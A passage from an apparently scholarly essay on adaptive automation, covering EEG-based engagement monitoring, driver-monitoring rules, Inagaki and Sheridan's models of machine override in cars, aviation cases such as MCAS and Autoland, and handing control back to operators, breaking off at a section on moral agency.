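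Freeman confirmed that this index produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive feedback, while two simpler indices showed no consistent pattern. Tracking was also better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03. Technical problems limited that comparison to 18 participants, and it covered only the periods of manual control. Giving people work when their attention falls is better than the deliberately unhelpful rule of giving it to them when their attention rises, but neither condition resembles an ordinary cockpit, where the division of work is fixed.

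Unlike a thermostat, Freeman's system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, not to its level. A heater that worked this way would come on whenever the room was cooling, even from 30 degrees. The system gave the joystick to an alert participant whose index dipped a little and took it from a drowsy one whose index was creeping up. Under negative feedback, the brain signals varied more than one would expect of a well-regulated quantity, and Freeman suspected that this rule was partly responsible.

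### The operator as the thing controlled

While tracking, the participant is a controller who sees the marker drift and pushes it back. But the computer also measures her engagement and corrects it, and in this outer loop she is the thing being controlled, as the heated room was. Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, call this arrangement a "loop upon a loop". In their diagram, the system's output is the operator's level of engagement, and the desired level is an input that can change with the phase of flight. A slower loop follows long-term trends and selects among strategies for correcting them.

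The pilot at Nagoya was a disturbance in a loop that controlled an aircraft. When a loop controls the pilot's engagement, the disturbances include boredom, worry about a sick child, and a decision to relax for a minute because the sky is clear. These are all the same in the mathematics, so the system may hand the joystick back to a pilot who is resting for a good reason as well as to one who has drifted off.

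Being regulated in this way is not degrading in itself. Some people with diabetes wear a device that measures their blood sugar and adjusts their insulin. This makes them the plant, or controlled system, in a control loop, usually gladly. The device serves a goal they already have. A drone operator can share the goal of staying alert enough to avoid a terrible mistake, but he may find it harder to share the goal of remaining usable for a fourteenth hour. The same sensors and index could serve either goal.

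The language of the field sometimes suggests the second goal. Cripe's *A Neuroadaptive Cognitive Deployment Framework for Human–System Integration* (2026) treats cognition as a "dynamically deployable system resource". The framework compares features of a person's current EEG with thresholds based on their resting EEG, and turns the differences into a score between 0 and 1. Its estimate of overload risk rises with task demands and falls as the score rises. When the estimated risk passes a limit, the machine can simplify the display or reduce the work.

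How an employer used the score would matter, and at present it would be a weak basis for any decision about a worker. Cripe tested only a resting version of the score, in a clinical sample of 243 adolescents and adults. Its strongest correlation with a group of standard cognitive tests was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Cripe leaves testing the real-time version to future work.

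Unlike a room, a person can learn what the loop is doing. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001), in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, divided 18 students into three groups of six. One group trained with a display of their engagement, on a scale from 1 to 6, and then practised estimating it when they heard a tone. A second group received the same training with false readings, and a control group received no feedback. A week later, all three groups did a 30-minute tracking task without a display. The system switched to a difficult manual version of the task if a participant's engagement index fell more than one standard deviation below baseline, and the computer took over the tracking if the index rose more than one standard deviation above it.

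| Group | Tracking error | Task switches | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feedback in training | 2.03 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| False feedback in training | 7.77 | 40.5 | 58.7 |
| No feedback | 6.62 | 40.3 | 66.7 |

The trained students made far fewer errors and triggered about half as many switches. Easier work does not explain the difference, since all three groups spent similar shares of their time in the automatic and difficult modes. But only the trained group had seen true scores for their tracking during practice, so some of the benefit may have come from that. The groups were also very small, with six people each.

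The researchers had told every participant how the system worked and what the levels meant. Yet in interviews afterwards, those without true feedback said that they could not tell when or why the task would switch, had not felt that their engagement was low when the difficult version arrived, and did not know how to raise it. Knowing the rule apparently helped them little, because they could not recognise the state it referred to.

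Training can return some control to the operator, perhaps more than the designer intended. Prinzel and colleagues point out that the system rewards a person for producing the brain pattern that makes the automation take a larger share of the work, and that with practice she may learn to adjust that share to her liking. A component such as a pump does not learn to control the system that regulates it. Stephens and colleagues recognise that operators can also learn this inadvertently, and want systems to allow for it.

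### Whether the aid helps

A system can time its assistance by watching for a falling index. A more elaborate method combines several signals, such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, in a classifier. This is a program that learns from examples to sort readings into states such as high and low workload. Engineers usually train it on recordings from the same operator or from a group of similar operators. Wilson, one of the contributors to Hancock and colleagues' history, argues that the monitoring has to be continuous because help at the wrong moment interferes with the operator and adds to the workload.

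Wilson and Russell tested this in 2007 on a simulated uninhabited aircraft task. An artificial neural network detected periods of high and low workload in real time, and the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help separately for each operator. Wilson later reported in Hancock and colleagues that performance improved significantly. Wilson and Russell also found that it improved significantly more than when help came at random times, so part of the benefit came from the timing.

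Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also tested the timing in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students did a tracking task while managing fuel, watching gauges for failures and remembering other displays. For half of them, the engagement index switched the tracking between manual and automatic. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. If reading an operator's brain activity improves the timing, the first group should have done better.

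Among the 36 students whose results they analysed, Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload. However, students whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to trust automation too readily remembered the displays better when the switching followed their own signals. Other studies of the same kind of system had found better tracking, so the null results do not refute the idea, but they do weaken the argument that brain monitoring improves performance.

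In a second experiment, the students could press the spacebar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking, and their partners again received the same schedule without any choice. The students who could choose managed fuel worse, with an error score of 182.8 against 127.7, and reported a heavier workload, at 73.5 against 60.5. Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to ask for help had become another task.

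This is a problem for the view that an operator keeps her standing by deciding each transfer herself, because she may prefer not to decide. But ten seconds is a short rest, and an operator who could hand over the tracking for five minutes might find the choice less of a burden. She could also choose the policy in advance, as a pilot does when arming a recovery system before take-off, and let the machine decide when to make each transfer.

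Using a simulation of drone route planning, Afergan (2014) suggested two ways to make the aid less disruptive. The system should act only when it has high confidence in its reading of the operator, which protects him from bad readings, and it should change only parts of the display that he has no reason to monitor, so that he still understands the screen. But he may not notice changes to parts he isn't watching and might never learn of the policy from his work, so he would need to know about it beforehand.

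In 2001 Prinzel and colleagues thought adaptive automation might be some years from practical use in cockpits, but by 2013 Hancock was already writing about a practical field technology. Automated help triggered by brain signals still looks more like a research programme than ordinary equipment. In *NeuroTeaming*, Paul, Lafond and Marois propose using the power in different EEG bands to divide tasks between a human pilot and an autonomous drone, for instance in search and rescue. Cripe's 2026 framework has not yet been tested on a working operator in real time. Most people who encounter a machine that monitors its operator will do so in a car.

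### Cameras and steering sensors in cars

A typical driver-monitoring camera sits on the steering column or the dashboard and uses infrared light so it works at night. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, how often she blinks and how long her eyelids stay closed. Systems without a camera check for signs of drowsiness, such as a lapse in the usual small steering corrections followed by a sudden large one, or a car that wanders in its lane. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect whether her hands are on it.

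All of these are only signs of attention. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about her mortgage. Stephens and colleagues associate long, steady gazes with over-engagement, a state in which a person fixes on one thing for too long and neglects everything else. A camera that checks only whether a driver's eyes are on the road could classify such a driver as attentive, and could classify her as distracted when she turns to look for a cyclist.

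The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 now requires some of this equipment. It made a drowsiness and attention warning compulsory in all new cars from July 2024. That system estimates alertness from the vehicle's movement or the driver's use of the controls. The regulation also requires a distraction warning, in new models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. The detailed rules mainly cover drivers looking down, towards a lap or a phone. The system must warn them after about three and a half seconds above 50 kilometres an hour, and after about six seconds at lower speeds.

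The European regulation also bars both systems from continuously recording or keeping data beyond what they need for their purpose within the closed loop. The systems must delete the data immediately after processing, and nobody may pass it to third parties, such as insurers. The preamble adds that such systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition, so a compliant car can detect that its driver is looking down without identifying her.

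In the United States, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 called for a federal standard, due by November 2024, for technology that passively monitors drivers for impairment, detects their blood alcohol, or does both, and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published an early request for comments in January 2024 but did not issue a final rule by the deadline. The Act also ordered research into monitoring drivers for distraction, but left open whether a requirement would follow.

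Under the European approach, the driver decides what to do about a warning, while under the American statute the car might prevent the person from driving. Stephens and colleagues suggest that a partly automated vehicle could also track its operator's mental state to assess whether she can take back control. She would then have to pass a continuous test before the car returned the steering to her, almost the reverse of the older arrangement, in which the person checked whether the machine was fit to be left alone.

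### From subject to object

Many people feel that being measured turns them from subjects with a point of view into objects that others inspect and manage. One argument for this view is that a monitoring system acts on signals the operator does not choose to give, so her own opinion of her state does not affect what happens next. On this argument, managing a person's condition without considering what she thinks about it amounts to treating her as an object.

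A system can monitor signals that an operator does not choose to give without reducing the operator to an object. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature also relies on such a signal, and she may believe the thermometer when he insists that he is well. The patient does not become an object, because she can still ask how he feels, tell him the reading and discuss what to do. Similarly, a drowsy driver may sincerely believe that she is alert, and one can take her seriously while considering other evidence alongside her account.

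Measurement can even help operators understand their own mental states better. Stephens and colleagues describe a method for training airline crews modelled on hypoxia training, in which pilots learn to recognise how too little oxygen affects them. Sensors record a trainee's physiological signals in a flight simulator, and classifiers estimate when the trainee's attention has narrowed or wandered. The trainee hears about these lapses in the debriefing and learns what they feel like.

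The argument that operators become components is much stronger when the system measures their state instead of asking them. The students in Prinzel's experiment who did not feel disengaged had no way to tell the system, and told the researchers in an interview after the task. The index may have been right and the students mistaken, or it may have responded to something other than engagement. Their disagreement with the index is a useful finding in a laboratory, but in a workplace with no interviewer, the system would act on the index whether or not the operator agreed.

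### A colleague who watches

Human colleagues also watch each other and step in. A co-pilot who sees the captain's head nodding may say something, and then take the controls. This does not make the captain a mere component, any more than a watching colleague makes a surgeon one, so the question is what changes when a machine does the same job.

The captain can also see when the co-pilot is watching her, assess his judgment, and notice if he is even sleepier than she is. She can't assess a camera in the same way, although a display of its current reading would help. But mutual observation probably matters less than it seems to. A driving examiner watches a candidate far more closely than the candidate watches him, and she still has her full standing as a person. Mutual observation matters mostly because it gives the person being watched grounds for trusting or challenging the watcher's conclusions.

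Like the surgeon who could say that the room was cold, the captain can explain herself to the person watching her. A car could check on its driver more crudely, by sounding a tone and waiting for her to press a button. The press would show that she was awake, but not why she had looked away. When there is no time for a question, the captain's colleague also has to act on what he sees, and she can explain only afterwards. An operator monitored by a machine needs a person to hear that explanation, because the machine cannot.

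EEG also reveals more than a colleague can observe. The co-pilot sees yawns and slow replies, which the captain can partly suppress. People rely on this control to keep a bad morning private and still do the job properly. An employer who reads their brain signals takes away some of that control, and would need a better reason than one who notices a yawn. The evidence that brain signals improve the timing of help is mixed, which makes such a reason harder to give, at least for now.

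The largest difference seems to be what happens to the observation afterwards. The co-pilot's memory of one nod will fade, and he will probably weigh it against years of flying together. A stored record lasts, and a manager who has never met the captain can search it for a purpose that nobody mentioned when the recording began. Colleagues can be indiscreet or vindictive, and a junior one may be too nervous to speak up, whereas a sensor would sound its warning regardless of rank. A designer can also decide what a sensor keeps. Under the European rule on deletion, the car's camera data is erased sooner than any co-pilot would forget what he saw, while the delivery driver's camera exists largely to produce a record.

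Choice is a smaller difference between a co-pilot and a monitoring machine than it may seem, because airline captains do not usually pick their co-pilots and cannot opt out of having one. But captains know that the co-pilot is there, what he is watching for, and roughly how he will respond. An operator can know the same about a machine if its owner explains the signals, the threshold and the response before the work begins, although Prinzel's results with students suggest that a briefing may not be enough without practice.

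In the training system that Stephens and colleagues describe, an instructor sees sensor-based estimates of the trainee's mental state on gauges beside live video of the simulator, and decides what is appropriate to pass on. If a gauge indicates that the trainee's attention has narrowed, she can reply that she was working through a checklist, and the instructor can check this against the recording.

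## When the system takes control away

An instructor reviewing a simulator recording has time to hear the trainee's explanation, but a driver approaching stationary traffic may have only two seconds to act. The car's designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the car will do if she does nothing. Under the principle of human-centred automation, the car is allowed to warn her but not to brake without her command.

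In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) make the best-developed case for letting the car act. They use probability theory to argue that machine-initiated transfer of control may be indispensable where safety is a major concern, even for designers who otherwise accept human-centred automation. They also doubt that it is wise to hold an operator responsible for an accident just because she had full authority, if she had almost no time to use it.

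### Two situations on the road

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, likens the failure of the driver described earlier to brake for the traffic ahead to an error of omission, and her lane change into the path of a vehicle she has not seen to an error of commission.

In both situations the car can sound a warning and leave the decision to the driver, or it can act by braking or resisting her steering. It can resist her steering in two ways. Hard protection ignores her steering for a while, and she cannot override it. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer than usual, but she can still change lanes by pushing harder.

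On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a warning is at level 4 because it suggests an action and leaves the driver to carry it out. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) places both kinds of protection at an added level, 6.5, where the machine acts and tells the person what it is doing at the same time. The machine does not wait for a veto because the driver would have no time to give one. It tells her what it is doing so that she isn't surprised when the wheel stiffens.

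For braking, the car monitors the road and checks the driver only if the road seems unsafe. For a lane change, it must first infer what the driver intends, because a fast car in the next lane is a danger only if she is about to move there. Itoh reports in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* that people driving a simulated truck began to check the side mirror much more often about ten seconds before changing lanes. This is a useful clue, but a driver may also check the mirror several times and decide to stay in her lane.

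### Braking for a driver who does not

Inagaki and Sheridan write U for an unsafe traffic situation and S for a safe one, A for a driver who is taking the relevant action and NA for one who is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's conclusion. So P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies a situation as unsafe when it really is unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it does so when the situation is safe. If the car only warns a driver who has failed to brake,

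P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

IA stands for "initiates action", so the last factor is the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time. If the car brakes by itself, that factor drops out:

P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer detects 95 per cent of dangerous situations and 98 per cent of failures to brake, and that 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents about 65 per cent of accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7), and automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent (0.95 × 0.98). In this model, automatic braking can never prevent fewer accidents than a warning, because the warning's success rate is also multiplied by the share of drivers who respond, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

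That result depends heavily on the assumptions. Both systems have the same sensors, the two kinds of sensing error are independent, and the brakes always work and always prevent the accident once the computer applies them. But giving both systems the same detection figures may make the warning look better than it is. A warning has to come early enough for the driver to understand it and react, whereas automatic braking can wait while the computer collects more evidence, which should reduce its false alarms.

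The computer can also make mistakes that affect a driver who needs no help. If it fails to detect that she is already braking, the car brakes a little harder than she expected. Inagaki and Sheridan think this would be rare, since pressure on the brake pedal is easy to detect. It is worse if the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one. For a driver who is rightly not braking, this happens with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning annoys her and may make her distrust the system, but a false emergency stop could cause the car behind to hit her.

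The formulas apply once a driver has failed to brake, but automatic braking might change how often that happens. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators feared drivers would rely on such systems and stop watching the road, so manufacturers designed automatic braking to reduce the damage from collisions rather than prevent them. In the invented figures, 35 per cent of accidents still happen with the warning and 7 per cent with automatic braking. Drivers would therefore have to fail to brake about five times as often with automatic braking before it lost its advantage.

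Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. They seldom see it work, it doesn't free them to do anything else, and they would have no chance to step in if it failed. Cruise control is more tempting to rely on because people use it every day and can relax while it is on. Frequent warnings can also change habits. In an experiment Itoh describes, some drivers who had experienced early alarms began to wait for the alarm before braking, and braked significantly later when it failed to sound. Regulators have since accepted automatic braking. Japan has required it on new models of domestic cars since November 2021, and the European Union has required it on new models since July 2022.

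### Blocking a lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan give three formulas for the probability of preventing an accident in an unsafe lane change. In the formulas, BO means the driver "breaks off" the manoeuvre.

Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection again prevents the most accidents because it does not depend on the driver's response. However, the car also intervenes against a safe lane change when the computer correctly detects what the driver is doing but wrongly classifies it as dangerous, which happens with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S).

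The number of mistakes depends on how many lane changes are safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that drivers make 1,000 lane changes, of which 20 are unsafe. The computer detects 90 per cent of lane changes, recognises 95 per cent of the unsafe ones, and mistakes 5 per cent of the safe ones for unsafe.

| Lane changes | Number | Calculation | Blocked by hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
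| Unsafe | 20 | 20 × 0.9 × 0.95 | about 17 |
| Safe | 980 | 980 × 0.9 × 0.05 | about 44 |

Hard protection stops 17 of the 20 dangerous manoeuvres, but it intervenes 61 times, and in 44 of those cases the driver was right. The computer classifies 95 per cent of traffic situations correctly, yet it is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it overrules the driver, because safe lane changes are much more common than unsafe ones.

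A careful driver would have more reason to complain. If only 2 of her 1,000 lane changes were unsafe, the same system would block about 2 unsafe changes and about 45 safe ones. A driver would have to make 50 unsafe lane changes in every 1,000 for correct and mistaken interventions to be equally common. Inagaki and Sheridan also note that no single threshold will satisfy drivers who differ in skill and perception of risk. They add that engineers tend to be conservative, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers.

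Despite these figures, letting the car overrule the driver could still be justified, because the two mistakes are not equally serious. Preventing 17 collisions may be worth making 44 drivers spend another minute behind a lorry. A better test is to compare hard protection with soft protection. If 80 per cent of drivers gave up an unsafe lane change when the wheel stiffened, soft protection would prevent about 14 of the 20 accidents. Hard protection would prevent about three more, but it would also stop 44 drivers from making a safe lane change that soft protection would let them make by pushing harder.

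Saving three lives, or even preventing damage to three cars, might well justify blocking 44 safe changes. It is harder to justify if one of the 44 drivers is steering around a child whom she can see and the sensors cannot detect. Better sensing that cut P("U"|S) from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the blocked safe changes from 44 to about 4, but Inagaki and Sheridan warn that this may not be easy. So a manufacturer who wants to give the machine final authority has to show that it catches most errors, how often it is wrong when it overrules someone, and how many accidents a veto prevents that firm resistance would not.

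The car may also apply protection when the driver does not intend to change lanes. She will probably not notice, because she can feel the resistance only if she turns the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan regard this as an advantage over an unnecessary warning, which would annoy her. That seems right about comfort, but she also cannot question an intervention she never discovers.

### What drivers accepted

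Inagaki and Sheridan cite driving simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though Inagaki and Sheridan report that it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may be reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want to do.

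*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) is an early report from the same research project. Ten students drove at about 80 kilometres an hour on a simulated motorway while answering a simple sum every three seconds, a task meant to make them less aware of the traffic. They all drove first without any aid. Half then drove with spoken warnings and afterwards with automatic action, while the other half did so in the reverse order. Each student met each kind of hazard twice under each condition, so the crash counts below are out of 20.

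| Hazard | No aid | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student changes lanes with a faster car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 |

For the lane change, the students rated hard protection as less acceptable than the warning (p = 0.018), although their ratings of how well the two worked did not differ significantly. For braking, neither rating differed significantly between the two. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was preferable in the lane-change scenario and automatic action in the braking one.

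The lane-change crashes are hard to reconcile with the later formulas, in which hard protection can never do worse than a warning. The difference between one crash and three could easily be chance with so few students, but it doesn't support the idea that the veto prevented any crash that a warning would not have. Practice may also explain part of the improvement over driving without an aid, because everyone drove unaided first.

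Another possible explanation for the students' reluctance is that they objected less to the veto than to the lack of an explanation for it. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, concluded that participants accepted automatic intervention as long as it could not surprise them. In their other 2006 paper, Inagaki and Itoh report that drivers did not always appreciate the safety functions when they failed to understand the purpose of an intervention. A driver can see the car that has just cut in front of her, so the reason for braking is obvious. But when the danger is in her blind spot, the wheel resists her for no visible reason. An experiment could test this explanation by showing drivers the hidden car at the moment the wheel locks.

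Researchers on the project also tested soft protection. Itoh reports that four lane-change situations, with ten trials each, produced 18 crashes without an aid, 4 with a warning and 2 with soft protection. One driver overrode the stiff wheel and crashed. Itoh thinks this driver believed the wheel had stiffened because of a vehicle visible in the mirror, when the cause was another vehicle in the blind spot. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) likewise reports that warnings sometimes failed and that mistaken reasoning could make soft protection less effective.

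The experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite assumed that the computer made no errors about the traffic or the driver, so it never blocked a safe lane change. The participants' reluctance therefore cannot have come from false vetoes in the simulator. On the invented figures above, most of an imperfect system's vetoes would be mistaken, and drivers would probably like it less than these participants liked theirs.

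### Rescue and prohibition

The participants' distinction between the two kinds of takeover may have some moral basis. A car that brakes for a driver who has not noticed the queue ahead does not overrule any decision of hers, and she would almost certainly want it to brake. But a driver who turns the wheel has made a decision, and hard protection prevents her from acting on it even if she has a good reason.

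But a driver who pulls out to overtake, into the path of a car she hasn't seen, is acting on a mistake. She doesn't want to hit anyone. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill wrote that if there is no time to warn the man, others may seize him without any real infringement of his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. By this reasoning, hard protection can rescue an operator just as automatic braking can.

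Mill added that when harm is possible but not certain, others should warn the man and leave the choice to him, since only he can judge whether his purpose is worth the risk. This counts against a hard veto, because a car's computer is rarely certain. However, Mill was discussing a risk to the man's own life. An unsafe lane change also endangers the people in the other car, who have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the driver passing the lorry.

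Inaction can also be deliberate. A driver may choose not to brake because she can see that the car ahead is about to turn off, or because she plans to steer around it. Automatic braking then overrules her judgment just as hard protection would. Whether the machine is opposing a reasonably informed decision seems to matter more than whether the driver is acting. People who are acting have made such a decision more often than people who are not, so the participants' preference is a reasonable guide, but it can mislead in both directions.

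This gives drivers a moral claim to some way of insisting on their choice, which soft protection provides. A driver who pushes harder shows that she means to turn, and she may know something the sensors have not detected. Her claim is weaker when she is wrong about the facts and her mistake would harm other people. Merely disliking correction is a poor reason to put a stranger in the next lane at risk, although a driver could reasonably choose a different car because of it.

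International law once seemed to rule out both forms of takeover. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", which, read strictly, forbids a car from choosing and carrying out an action itself. An amendment that took effect in 2016 permits systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

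### Three systems in the air

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. A computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not pull up, the system rolls it upright and climbs. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground at more than 600 knots. The system pulled the jet out of the dive, and he regained consciousness and flew home. The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

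Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that treated deliberate low flying as an emergency would be dangerous. The engineers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already. Inagaki and Sheridan identified the same advantage of a late decision in automatic braking. Pilots can also override the recovery or switch the system off.

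Emergency automatic landing systems land an aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration first approved Garmin's Autoland in May 2020, for a small turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland then selects an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway.

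Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took control automatically, and a synthetic voice told air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the company that operated the aircraft, both pilots were in fact conscious and had put on their oxygen masks, and they decided to leave the system in control. It landed them safely near Denver. Autoland had taken over without their command and on a mistaken inference about their condition. But because they knew what it was doing and could have taken control back, their decision to leave it in control comes close to consent after the fact.

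MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX, had a much worse outcome. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

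On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 set off MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times with the electric trim switches on his control column. Each time, MCAS stopped for a few seconds and then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS also responded to false sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut off electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

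In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, both crews were like a driver making a safe lane change. They were doing the right thing, and the computer opposed them because of a false reading. In the model, such a mistake is a single event with a certain probability, but the failed sensor caused the same mistake repeatedly. A five per cent error rate is tolerable if the errors are spread over many drivers, but much less tolerable if they all occur on one aircraft within ten minutes.

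MCAS also shows that being able to override a machine may not help much. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches or disable it with the cut-out switches, so it was closer to a soft protection than a hard one. A crew on the same Lion Air aircraft had disabled it the day before the crash. But the crew of Flight 610 did not know the system existed, and had to work out what was happening amid several other alarms. By the time the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, the aircraft was moving too fast for the manual trim wheel to help. When the Federal Aviation Administration cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never to push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column.

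### Handing control back

Control also passes in the other direction, when the automation cannot continue and the person has to take over. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, classify transfers by whether the driver or the automation starts them and which is in control afterwards. A driver who chooses to take over is usually prepared, but one who has to because the automation has reached its limits may not be. Lu and de Winter recommend that automation should not act without a person's consent unless the person would otherwise come to harm, as when a driver has a heart attack. When the automation demands that the driver take over, however, the driver may agree and still be unable to drive safely.

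Bainbridge explained why even experienced, well-motivated operators may be unready for this. Manual skills decline without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. These correspond to the gain and timing in the old equations for a human controller. An operator who has lost this sense may make a chemical process swing back and forth around its target. He then has trouble telling whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the odd behavior. He also tends to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

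An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs to know the recent history of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this and must act on very little information. The automation may also have masked the problem. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already close to failure. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

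An attentive operator might notice trouble sooner, but vigilance experiments, she wrote, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Requiring them to write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if designers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

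Designers also treat a person as a component when they rely on a reserve operator as they would a standby pump, which they can expect to reach full pressure within seconds after months of idleness. They often do this even though they keep the operator for his judgment, which needs practice and information. Operators seem to have noticed this need. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She saw skill as part of what lets an operator know that he can take over if he has to.

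The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how quickly a handover from autopilot to crew can go wrong. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the aircraft.

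Drivers have even less time, and estimates of how much they need vary. Lu and de Winter cite one study that recommended at least seven seconds' warning for a safe takeover, and another in which drivers took around 40 seconds to regain stable control. The studies measured different things, since a driver can have hands on the wheel and eyes on the road before regaining stable control. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 210 metres in seven seconds and about 1.2 kilometres in 40.

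Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, compared drivers who received a request to take over with drivers who began the transfer themselves. The 16 participants searched for arrows on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself, then took back the steering with no time limit. They took about 5 seconds after a request and about 9.5 seconds when they began the transfer themselves. Those who began it were more engaged with the driving afterwards, even though they took longer. However, they did not choose the moment entirely freely, because the researchers had told them to take over after a set number of searches.

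Maggi and colleagues also tried returning control in stages, with the car continuing to assist the steering for a few seconds. This worked better when the car started the transfer. When the driver started it, withholding some control worsened both performance and comfort, and the driver applied more force to the wheel against strong lane-keeping assistance. A gradual transfer can therefore help an unprepared driver but hinder one who is ready to take over.

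Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things can go wrong. If a failure develops over minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening, provided he practises by controlling the process for part of each shift or on a simulator. If it develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the process. She added that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators rarely get to practise on real faults.

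If a machine can shut down easily and with little loss, it can do that instead of handing control to the operator. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, study this approach for drowsy drivers in partly automated cars. They note that existing systems for detecting drowsiness tend to be unreliable, so such a car will sometimes stop for a driver who is wide awake. A stationary car can also be a hazard on a motorway, but stopping gives the driver time to recover or call for help. Aircraft can't stop this way because they have to keep flying until a person or an automated system lands them.

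## Whether a person who can be overridden still acts as a moral agent

A system that can take control from its operator usually does not. A driver sees a queue ahead and brakes to a stop, in a car that would have braked a moment later if she had not. Since the car would have stopped anyway, one may wonder whether her braking still counts as the act of a moral agent.

Whether an operator who can be overridden still acts as a moral agent is a separate question from who should pay or apologise after a crash. In a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), John Martin Fischer distinguishes being responsible for something from being held responsible for it. An act can belong to a person in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate in principle, even if nobody responds to it or a particular response would be unfair. A machine that can overrule an operator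 threatens her agency only if it stops her acts from belonging to her in this way.

### A device that never has to act

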